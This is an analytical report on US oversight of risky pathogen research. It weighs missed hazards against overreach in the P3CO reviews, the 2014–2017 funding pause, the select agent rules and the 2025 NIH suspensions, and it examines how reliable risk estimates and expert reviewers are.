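| Ability to perform reviews | Inadequate: agencies had no standard for deciding which proposals to refer |
| Transparency | Inadequate: the department disclosed neither the reviewers' qualifications nor how they applied the criteria |
| Technical expertise | Impossible to assess fully, because of the secrecy |
| Independence | No shortcoming reported; internal committees at the funding agencies handled referrals |
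| Enforcement authority | No shortcoming reported; the review group could only advise, but NIAID wrote its advice into the two grants examined |

The missing standard was for how to interpret "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. If a project had a 70 per cent chance of producing an enhanced pathogen, only officials who used the first meaning would refer it. Under either meaning, officials would not refer a project with a 30 per cent chance, even if the possible harm were enormous.

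Officials at the health department and CDC said clearer criteria would help, while NIH officials called the criteria well defined. NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance, which told staff to err on the side of inclusion. HHS OIG recommended that NIH check whether staff were following it.

The department defended its secrecy by saying that people had threatened staff whom they associated with gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but GAO pointed out that the department could still publish the reviewers' qualifications. GAO was arguably too generous about independence, because NIAID's staff and leaders decided whether research that NIAID wanted to fund should go to outside reviewers.

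NSABB reached similar conclusions in its 2023 report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*. It criticised P3CO for concentrating on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A virus that kills 1 per cent of the people it infects may not seem highly virulent, but it would kill a million people if it infected 100 million. The board also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, and requiring scientists and their institutions to help identify risky proposals instead of leaving this to the funding agency. The short-lived May 2024 policy lowered the threshold for severity.

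### Do few referrals mean that there was little to refer?

By September 2022, NIH had referred only three proposals under P3CO, all on influenza and all from NIAID. A fourth followed in 2024, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the health department office that coordinated the reviews. Two of the four were projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and that the 2014 pause had interrupted, so the framework led to the review of only two new proposals in total.

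According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the existing rules say the small number of such projects shows that oversight was adequate. The argument has some merit, since few laboratories can do the work and CDC had received no funding requests for it by September 2022. But P3CO's narrow definition would also have kept the number down, and some scientists may have avoided proposing experiments that would require a long extra review.

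But in 2014 NIH identified 21 projects or awards that contained experiments subject to the funding pause. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the pause covered only three kinds of virus but did not require a virus to be likely to cause a pandemic. Even so, the drop from 21 projects at one moment to two new proposals over several years suggests that the rules or the people applying them were excluding a lot of research from review.

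The number of referrals can't show which explanation is right, because it depends on both how many proposals met the definition and what fraction of them officials recognised. Two new referrals could mean that two proposals met the definition and officials recognised both, or that 20 did and officials recognised a tenth of them.

To distinguish between these possibilities, independent experts would have to re-examine proposals that NIH did not refer. If they read a random sample of 300 and found none that qualified, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all unreferred proposals qualified. Neither audit did this. GAO looked closely at one grant that NIH had not referred, and the inspector general looked at three but did not assess the science.

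ASPR reports that the review group found the enhanced-pathogen work in both new proposals unacceptable as proposed. GAO says the group would have accepted the 2019 proposal with extra precautions, but both agencies agree that NIH funded it only without the enhanced-pathogen work. The 2024 proposal, which ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* describes as mainly enhanced-pathogen research, received no funding. The group was evidently willing to object, so it mattered a great deal which proposals NIH sent to it.

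### Which misses could an earlier review have caught?

The horsepox result was the easiest to foresee, because the team made what it set out to make. A reviewer only had to ask what success would show other people. David Evans had an answer to that question, so asking it might not have stopped the project, but specialists could have debated the matter before the virus existed.

NIH also had a good opportunity with the later experiments under the EcoHealth grant, because it saw the plans and could have asked independent specialists to examine them. Nobody can know whether the specialists would have rejected the plans. NIH could not have prevented the first two hybrids in 2016, because it learned of them nine months after their creation. A condition in the original grant requiring notice before any such work might have prevented them.

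The federal government could have reviewed the Boston University study earlier only if the university had been required to tell the funder about related experiments that it paid for with its own money. The July 2026 policy requires institutions to report some research of this kind, but only once a year, which may be too late to change an experiment.

Any review of the proposal would probably have missed the mousepox result. Reviewers could have acted once the first vaccinated mice died, for example by bringing in people who knew about smallpox and biological weapons, but by then they could have influenced only further experiments and publication.

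Review is least effective for laboratories that the authorities do not know about. GAO warned that an accident could come from "unknown actors in unknown locations", and better definitions or more expert committees would not help find them.

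## Where did restrictions go further than the risk?

Officials have also stopped or slowed research that posed much less danger than they feared. There is enough evidence to examine three American restrictions: the pause in funding for some virus research from 2014 to 2017, the security rules for listed pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001, and the suspension of more than 40 NIH projects in 2025. Most of the complainants are scientists who lost money or time, so their complaints alone can't establish that a restriction was excessive.

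### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The accidents that led to the pause did not involve the kind of research it stopped. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how federal laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. Nobody had been trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, but if the country's best laboratories could make such mistakes, one of them might also let an enhanced virus escape. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks. A rival group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work could be done safely and that its results were often too unexpected for anyone to weigh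 the risks and benefits accurately.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. According to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), researchers on government contracts had to stop, while those with grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The government planned to finish its review in 12 months, but the pause lasted 38.

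The restrictions affected few laboratories. NIH first identified 18 projects, and the total later reached 21. The Congressional Research Service points out that NIAID alone issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year.

For those laboratories, though, the pause was broader than the risk that prompted it. MERS does not make mice ill, so scientists could not use ordinary mice to test vaccines and drugs against it. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, was altering the virus to make mice ill. Asked whether he was making it more dangerous, he answered, "If you're a mouse, the answer is probably yes" (NPR's *How tilt toward safety stopped scientists virus research*). Because the pause applied to any mammal, his work had to stop. Adapting a virus to mice does not necessarily make it more dangerous to people, although it could change the virus in unexpected ways.

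KPBS (2014) reported that some MERS researchers received permission to resume that December. Over the following years, ten of the 21 projects, all on influenza or MERS, received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017). To grant one, the head of the funding agency had to state in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Epstein stresses "urgently" because necessary work that could wait did not qualify. Officials may therefore have thought some of the ten projects risky but too valuable to delay, so the exceptions don't prove that they had come to think the projects safe.

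Influenza researchers lost more. Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he would have to pause further studies of how H5N1 spreads, which the government had already approved. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told NSABB that NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included monitoring circulating flu viruses (WGBH's *Scientists fight for superbug research as U.S. pauses funding* (2014)). The health department said in guidance the next month that the pause was not meant to affect surveillance, so the order seems to have been a mistake.

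Eleven projects never received an exception. When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins called them "probably obsolete" and expected any researchers who wanted to continue to reapply. Two interrupted influenza projects did go ahead after P3CO review. How much was lost with the rest depends on the value of the experiments. Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, had called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. In 2017 he argued that genetically modifying viruses in this way risked an accidental pandemic and had "done almost nothing" to improve preparedness, which, if true, means the country gave up very little.

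The pause clearly went too far when it stopped surveillance, and probably when it stopped the mouse work. It is much less clear that it went too far in stopping experiments meant to make flu viruses spread more easily. Even for those experiments, the pause continued after the evidence had been gathered. The government's contractor delivered its analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016 and NSABB gave its advice in May, but officials took another 19 months to settle the policy and lift the pause.

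### What the select agent rules did to anthrax and Ebola research

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in the United States. He had lied about having a laboratory, but no law prohibited him from owning the bacteria. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, explains in *Pathogen Security* how this led Congress to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996. After the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five of them, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed a listed agent. Laboratories had to register, submit staff for background checks and accept inspections.

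Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for the effect of these laws in the scientific literature. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, leaving out those the rules would not have affected, such as review articles. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the select-agent list. They also tracked who wrote the papers and which institutions worked together, and used two funding databases to calculate how many papers were published per million dollars of research funding.

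Papers on anthrax and Ebola increased markedly after the rules took effect, and so did the funding. But each million dollars produced fewer papers.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. Part of the increase was unrelated to the rules, because papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. Dividing by that rise leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

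Even these smaller figures probably overstate the rules' effect. Morse objects that the study did not account for the kind of research the money paid for, or for the rising prices of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, though this would have affected *Klebsiella* too. The new rules and the new money came at the same time, in response to the same attacks, and a sudden increase in funding can itself lower the number of papers per dollar, since some of it may go to equipment or vaccine development that yields few publications. The gap between anthrax and Ebola is another reason for caution, because the same laws covered both. Ebola laboratories may already have been so tightly controlled that the laws added less, or something else may have made anthrax research expensive.

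The researchers' accounts are better evidence that the rules slowed them down. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the study, said some had told her their work took twice as long because of the paperwork. They had to record exact volumes even when moving small samples between containers in the same laboratory, and they spent research money on guards, cameras and walls (Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, recalled that in 1998 she got clearance for the highest-security area in about a month. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. Some of that delay came from the Army's own stricter rules.

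Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated.

It is hard to say what the country gained in return, because there are no comparable figures from before the rules. The record under the rules was good. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents and none of theft. They transferred agents 3,412 times, and only one shipment was confirmed lost. Locking up laboratory stocks also offers limited protection, because someone with some training can isolate many of the listed microbes from nature.

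From 2005 officials applied the same controls to every listed agent, which does look excessive because the agents differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In 2009 NSABB advised shortening the list or dividing it into levels. A presidential order the next year led officials to pick out 13 agents that posed the greatest risk and set extra security requirements for them. This matched the controls to the danger somewhat better, but adding requirements for the most dangerous agents did not ease the controls on laboratories that work with milder ones.

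### The suspensions of 2025

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 directed agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) said that NIH would end its support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support everywhere else. Grant holders had 12 days to check their own work for further cases of such research. In 2014 scientists could ask for an exception, but in 2025 NIH said it would accept no such requests.

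By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease. NIH had flagged 12 of these because the work might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, sent the White House a letter naming another 172 awards that might be suspended.

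NIAID staff picked out projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, decided which ones did, and removed the rest from their list. Memoli overruled them and had them submit the full list. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that this returned nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list, though the agency's reviewers had considered them safe.

NIH defended the decision in a post that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. It said staff were only supposed to identify projects that could meet the definition, but had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did. The pause was temporary, and officials would make final decisions under the new policy.

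This argument has some merit. NIAID had chosen to fund these projects and had a reason to keep the list short, and a brief pause while someone else looked at them would have done little harm. But NIH's notice in June applied to projects "meeting the definition", and nobody can tell whether a project meets a definition without assessing it. The pause was also long, because the new policy took more than a year and the projects then had to wait for a review body that did not yet exist.

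Treatment Action Group argues that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Other studies were meant to weaken the bacterium. All had passed scientific review and met the existing biosafety rules. The group has an obvious interest in the research, and it may go too far in saying that the studies would not make the bacterium more resistant, since scientists sometimes produce resistant bacteria to learn how resistance works. A better argument is that scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous new epidemic, as 虎嗅网 notes.

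虎嗅网 reports that the 40 projects were still suspended in late summer 2026 and that NIH had halted at least several more. Some of the suspended studies examined antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not use a pathogen directly.

This is the most convincing case of overreach among the three. Government specialists had reviewed and cleared some of the projects, scientists could not ask for an exception, and laboratories that didn't have the virus couldn't accidentally release it.

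### Reactions to the July 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy turned the temporary suspension into a permanent funding ban with a similarly broad definition. Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford and still favours tighter controls, said that the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)).

The policy could easily be too strict and too loose at once, because its test of harm is vague. A relaxed official could approve a risky flu experiment while a nervous one at another university stops a harmless study of tuberculosis. Making the policy stricter or looser overall would not fix this.

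Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy was "intended to put a chill" on all research related to infectious disease. It is hard to know what its drafters intended. She also argues that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is why they do it. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of banning research that helps people detect and treat disease. He also worries that the penalties will drive scientists away from valuable work.

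Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The policy's defenders have a good answer to the first question, which is that under P3CO, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should review it. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer assess their own work. His *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also presents the policy as the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives, backed by strong enforcement. The policy's drafters say it does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

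Independent review should let fewer dangerous projects through. It does much less for harmless projects that scientists drop before review, and a promise about medical products does little for the basic research done years earlier.

### Stopped work, delay, lost people and lost knowledge

A count of cancelled grants would leave out much of the research that stopped during the 2014 pause. The government's contractor interviewed 86 researchers, officials and industry representatives during the pause. Meyer and Casagrande (2016) report in *Additional Interview Data* that several institutions read the definition of gain-of-function research so cautiously that they probably stopped some projects unnecessarily. One researcher said that a biotechnology company had halted every study that might look like gain-of-function research, even the kinds that officials had exempted, because it feared bad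 publicity.

Delaying research can do little harm or a great deal. Two months without a mouse model for MERS mattered little unless an outbreak grew in the meantime. Tuberculosis, however, kills about 1.3 million people a year. If the suspended studies had a one in 100 chance of leading to a treatment that prevents 1 per cent of those deaths, each year's delay would lead to 130 more deaths on average. Nobody knows the real odds, but even a small chance of progress matters a lot for a disease this common.

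A delay can also end research permanently. Scientists told Meyer and Casagrande that a pause might force a small laboratory with a single line of research to close, while a large one with many projects could survive. Some laboratory heads would no longer give students gain-of-function projects, in case another pause kept them from graduating.

Restrictions can drive people away from a field. The manager of one high-containment laboratory said that training newcomers took up 70 per cent of her time in 2012 and about 5 per cent by 2016. In an informal poll published in January 2015, more than a quarter of the students and young researchers who replied said they were now less likely to work on influenza, SARS or MERS, while 5 per cent said they were more likely to. This evidence is weak, because the people interviewed had a stake in the policy, the contractor spoke to no university administrators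 who could confirm what they said, and people do not always do what they tell a poll.

The evidence from the select agent rules is mixed. Some well-known scientists publicly gave up select-agent research when the laws passed. But Dias and colleagues found that many new authors entered the field after 2002, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Many of them soon left, and Morse suggests they may have been graduate students who changed subjects after finishing their degrees. At the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval to work with select agents. By 2023 both numbers had fallen by more than a third, though changes to the list could account for some of that.

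Finally, a restriction can increase the danger it was meant to reduce by depriving people of knowledge they need to defend themselves against disease. In 2009 an American soldier in Afghanistan died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, and his body went to a German institute for study. Nine months later Hensley's laboratory was still trying to get a sample of the virus that killed him. More recently, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned its scientists from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers complained that the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

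Officials often hope that scientists will switch to safer methods, such as working with weakened viruses. Many of the scientists Meyer and Casagrande interviewed were willing to switch. But nobody had established when a weakened virus behaves enough like the real one for the results to be useful, and studies to settle this were hard to fund because reviewers did not find them exciting. A government that restricts the dangerous method should pay for those studies, because otherwise it may also lose the knowledge that the research would have produced.

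### How could anyone show that a restriction was excessive?

A restriction is worth having if

p × r × H > C

where p is the chance that the research would cause a disaster, r is the share of that chance that the restriction removes, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is everything the restriction costs. The feared disaster not happening says very little about p when p is small.

Suppose all 21 projects had continued through the 38 months of the 2014 pause, a total of about 66 project-years, and that an accident would have killed 10 million people. If the chance of an accident was one in 100,000 per project-year, the pause would have saved about 6,600 lives on average. If the chance was one in 10 million, it would have saved about 66. In both cases, the chance of seeing no accident would have been above 99.9 per cent, so letting the work continue and watching what happened could not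 have shown which estimate was right.

Experience settled the question for recombinant DNA, but only after an enormous number of experiments under the loosened rules. A few dozen virus projects a year can never provide that much evidence.

It is much easier to show that part of a restriction was useless. If r is zero, the restriction can't be worth imposing, however large p and H are. Stopping flu surveillance, or an antibody study that involves no pathogen, does nothing to prevent a laboratory accident, and we can see that without estimating the odds of a pandemic. Most of the well-supported complaints about the three restrictions are of this kind, and officials could have addressed them while keeping the controls on the riskiest experiments.

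For projects that do involve some danger, the best available check is a second opinion from people with nothing to gain. The NIAID staff who cleared the tuberculosis studies knew the science, but their institute had funded the work. Memoli answered to a White House that wanted the work stopped. Specialists independent of both NIAID and the White House could read the suspended proposals without knowing what NIH had decided, then publish how many they would have stopped. If they cleared nearly all of them, that would be strong evidence of false alarms. The reading would take a few weeks.

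## How well can reviewers predict danger?

Specialists with no stake in a decision still make mistakes. When very few projects are dangerous, even reviewers with a low error rate will flag far more safe projects than dangerous ones.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose a funder receives 10,000 proposals, 10 of which are seriously dangerous. Its reviewers catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They flag about 508 proposals in total, and only 8 of these, about 1.6 per cent, are dangerous. If they wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the harmless proposals, about 7 per cent of the flagged proposals would be dangerous.

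In general, let d be the share of proposals that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous ones that reviewers catch, and f the share of harmless ones that they wrongly flag. Then

share of flags that are right = s × d / (s × d + f × (1 − d))

Because so few proposals are dangerous (d), the accuracy of reviewers' flags depends much more on the share of safe proposals they wrongly flag (f) than on the share of dangerous ones they catch (s). If reviewers caught all 10 dangerous proposals but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, only 2 per cent of their flags would be correct. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows d, s or f for any real review system.

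A second stage of review helps a lot. Suppose a separate panel, as accurate as the first reviewers, examines the 508 flagged proposals.

| | Flags | Dangerous projects caught | Dangerous projects missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 5% wrongly flagged | 508 | 8 | 2 | 1.6% |
| One stage, 1% wrongly flagged | 108 | 8 | 2 | 7% |
| Two stages, each 5% wrongly flagged | 31 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 20% |

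The panel clears about 475 harmless projects but also, on average, 1.6 dangerous ones. This assumes the two groups make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same description from the applicant, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second stage will add less.

Neither stage finds the two dangerous proposals that the first reviewers cleared, and a random audit would probably miss both too. Even if auditors read a quarter of the cleared proposals, the most that the July 2026 policy allows, and recognised every dangerous one they read, they would have a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two. An audit is more useful for estimating how many dangerous proposals reviewers miss. If the auditors read that quarter and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95 per cent confident that the reviewers had missed no more than ten.

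Journal editors flag far fewer than 5 per cent of manuscripts. Rappert reports that of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, only 3 went for extra security review, or about 2 in every 10,000. The Nature Publishing Group's rate works out at about 4 in 10,000. If 10 in every 10,000 manuscripts were dangerous, these editors would have missed most of them even if every flag was right, but dangerous manuscripts may be rarer than that.

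### Two estimates of the same risk

*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) describes early estimates of the accident risk as "widely divergent", even though accidents should be easier to predict than deliberate misuse because past accidents are on record. The best-known dispute was about bird flu viruses that scientists had altered to spread between ferrets.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) used two accident records to estimate the risk that laboratory work would cause a pandemic. US laboratories registered to work with select agents had reported 4 infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work,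 or about one for every 100 full-time worker-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied each rate by 5 to 60 per cent, their range for the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. This gave a risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, or 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year.

The estimated death toll ranges from 2 million to 1.4 billion. The low figure looks like a mistake, because the inputs used for it (24 per cent of 7 billion people infected, 1 per cent of whom die) give about 17 million.

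Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these figures did not account for the precautions in his Rotterdam laboratory. Staff worked through airtight gloves in sealed cabinets, and worked in pairs when handling animals. He calculated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once every 33 billion years. Per worker, his estimate is about two billion times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

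| What Fouchier changed | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate of 1 in 70,000 worker-years, not 1 in 100 | 700 | No viral infections in the select-agent record |
| Better equipment and training | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | 65 per cent effectiveness in the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80 per cent effectiveness |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumed, citing studies of vaccines and drugs |
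| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 people to one or none |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Weaker spread than ordinary flu in ferrets |

Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) lower Fouchier's estimate by a factor of 100,000. In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary and said no data supported the factor for quarantine. They thought treatment and vaccination would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also said Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the accident record had already received vaccines and drugs.

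The other large difference is the starting infection rate. Fouchier's 70,000 worker-years cover everyone with permission to handle select agents, including people who worked with bacteria or seldom entered the laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that the true rate of an event nobody has observed could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of years observed. Nobody had published how many of the 70,000 worker-years involved viruses at this level of containment.

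A more basic problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards' effects together as if each worked whether or not the others failed. Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation in which around 5 to 15 per cent of infections went undetected. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together can reduce the risk of spread by at most a factor of ten, even if they work perfectly in the other nine cases. Accidents can also happen elsewhere. In the CDC incidents of 2014, staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was safe.

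Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to his own, but his critics' highest estimate of the risk, 0.6 per cent per worker-year, is also hard to believe. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals as of 2017. If each had ten full-time workers on this research, that estimate would mean almost one pandemic a year, and nothing like that has happened. But a risk of 0.01 per cent per laboratory-year is consistent with experience, and would give the 14 laboratories about a 1.4 per cent chance of causing a pandemic in a decade.

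The accident record is weak evidence of how often an infection would spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of releases in the United States from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected people passed the disease on. Eleven cases without spread are compatible with a chance of spread as high as about one in four, and none involved a virus.

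The two sides also disagreed about how well ferret experiments predict danger to people. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would also weaken the case for the research, since its supporters wanted to use the ferret results to recognise dangerous viruses in nature. If only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets were dangerous to people, the accident risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms.

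### What the 2016 study could settle

According to NSABB (2016), NIH commissioned an ethical analysis and a separate, independent study of the risks and benefits by Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that interviewed researchers during the pause. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, which Casagrande (2016) presented to the board, summarises the eight-month study. The team divided an accident into steps: a person becomes infected, the outbreak escapes local control, and the disease spreads around the world. It then used models to compare altered viruses with natural ones at each step.

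The team found that only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. The same kind of change could raise the risk a great deal for one group of viruses and hardly at all for another, so a rule based only on the kind of change will flag some work that adds little risk. The team also concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety. If an insider secretly infected a member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years, that would create as much risk as accidents do.

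To assess benefits, the team asked whether safer research could provide the same knowledge. For coronaviruses, scientists needed some altered strains to create animals in which they could study the disease and test treatments. For other questions, there were safer alternatives.

Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that their team was asked, among other things, to estimate the absolute risk of a pandemic, but could give only relative risks because they lacked the data. Human error was the largest source of danger. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the team found only one source of error rates measured in their own field, a study of bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They borrowed the other rates, mainly from aerospace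 and nuclear power.

The team also could not work out how much faster a virus would spread in a city if it spread better between ferrets, a step that Casagrande's summary calls "impossible". *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) nevertheless interprets the study as suggesting a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year that an accident with this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. If such a pandemic killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 200 to 10,000 deaths a year. Officials could reasonably fund the research if the expected toll were 200 but not if it were 10,000.

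Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and he covered only the chapter on accidents.

### Do reviewers agree with one another?

Most committees have no such study to consult, so they rely on their own judgement. The best evidence on how much those judgements agree comes from Greene, Alexanian and Palmer's *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025). They recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students and offered them the same four projects from an international student competition in synthetic biology. Between 8 and 11 of the experts assessed each project. They read a few pages of background, answered questions based on federal guidance, rated the risk from 1 to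 5, and decided which of eight precautions to recommend.

On two projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores, and they varied at least as much as the students' ratings. Two experts who read the same project agreed on whether to recommend a precaution about 60 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree about 58 per cent of the time.

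Experts agreed more often, 81 per cent of the time, about whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because few wanted to do either. Two of eight wanted to stop a project involving insects, and one of eight wanted to stop another on the drug psilocybin. Greene and colleagues calculated that a panel of five, the minimum for an institutional review entity, would have a 23.7 per cent chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the insect project, and a 51.3 per cent chance for the psilocybin project. Whether a proposal faces serious opposition could therefore depend on which university reviews it.

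These two percentages are rough. When two out of eight people object, the true share of experts who would object could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. Greene and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose borderline projects and that reviewers worked alone and could not question the researchers. Real committees probably agree more often, especially about clearly dangerous work. But none of the four projects would have required a formal review under federal policy at the time, and committees have to rely most on judgement in borderline cases.

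The experts disagreed even more about synthetic biology as a whole, with estimates of how much of it had the potential to be DURC ranging from 3 to 100 per cent. Committee members whose views differ that much are probably using different definitions as well as different facts.

*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), a survey of biosafety professionals, found that 52 per cent of those in government and 17 per cent of those in companies said their workplace did what they considered dual-use research of concern (DURC). Government laboratories may do more of it, or their staff may apply the label more readily. Respondents didn't classify the same projects, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

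Greene and colleagues suggest that committee members write down their views before any discussion, so that a confident colleague does not sway them too early. They also want review forms to ask exactly what harm could occur and how. Both changes would take little effort and would show whether members disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept. They would not show who was right, because even a unanimous committee can be wrong.

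### Experts also disagree about the benefits

GAO found no outbreak definitively caused by gain-of-function research of concern. In its January 2026 report, it also examined the research's benefits. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. The eight split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose them to provide a range of views, so the split does not show what scientists in general think.

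Supporters and critics disagree partly about what counts as helping. Supporters credit research that adds to knowledge others later use to design a vaccine, while critics count only research that led directly to a product. One expert said the work had helped scientists grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells to test a vaccine. Another said developers respond to threats found in nature, so a mutation made in a laboratory is of no practical use to them.

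Neither standard is quite right for deciding what to fund. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in 2014 that the alternative to a risky experiment is other research with the same money, which might also bring unexpected benefits. Reviewers therefore need to estimate how much more the risky experiment would achieve than that other research, and they can't do this from a list of past discoveries.

### Why reviewers need a public record

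NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the DURC list. The health department's agencies reported to the White House on the risks reviewers found in DURC projects and the precautions taken. They did not routinely publish this information. FDA officials said nobody required their agency to publish it, while CDC and ASPR officials supported releasing general figures. The health department neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more, but promised transparency once a new policy was in place.

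Publishing the number of flags would be a start but, as with the P3CO referrals, would not show how often reviewers are wrong. In the example of 10,000 proposals, the funder would see 508 flags and 9,492 clearances. It could not tell that 500 of the flags were false alarms or that two of the clearances were misses unless someone re-examined samples of both groups. To do this fairly, the second reviewers would need to know what the first reviewers saw, what harm they feared and why they decided as they did.

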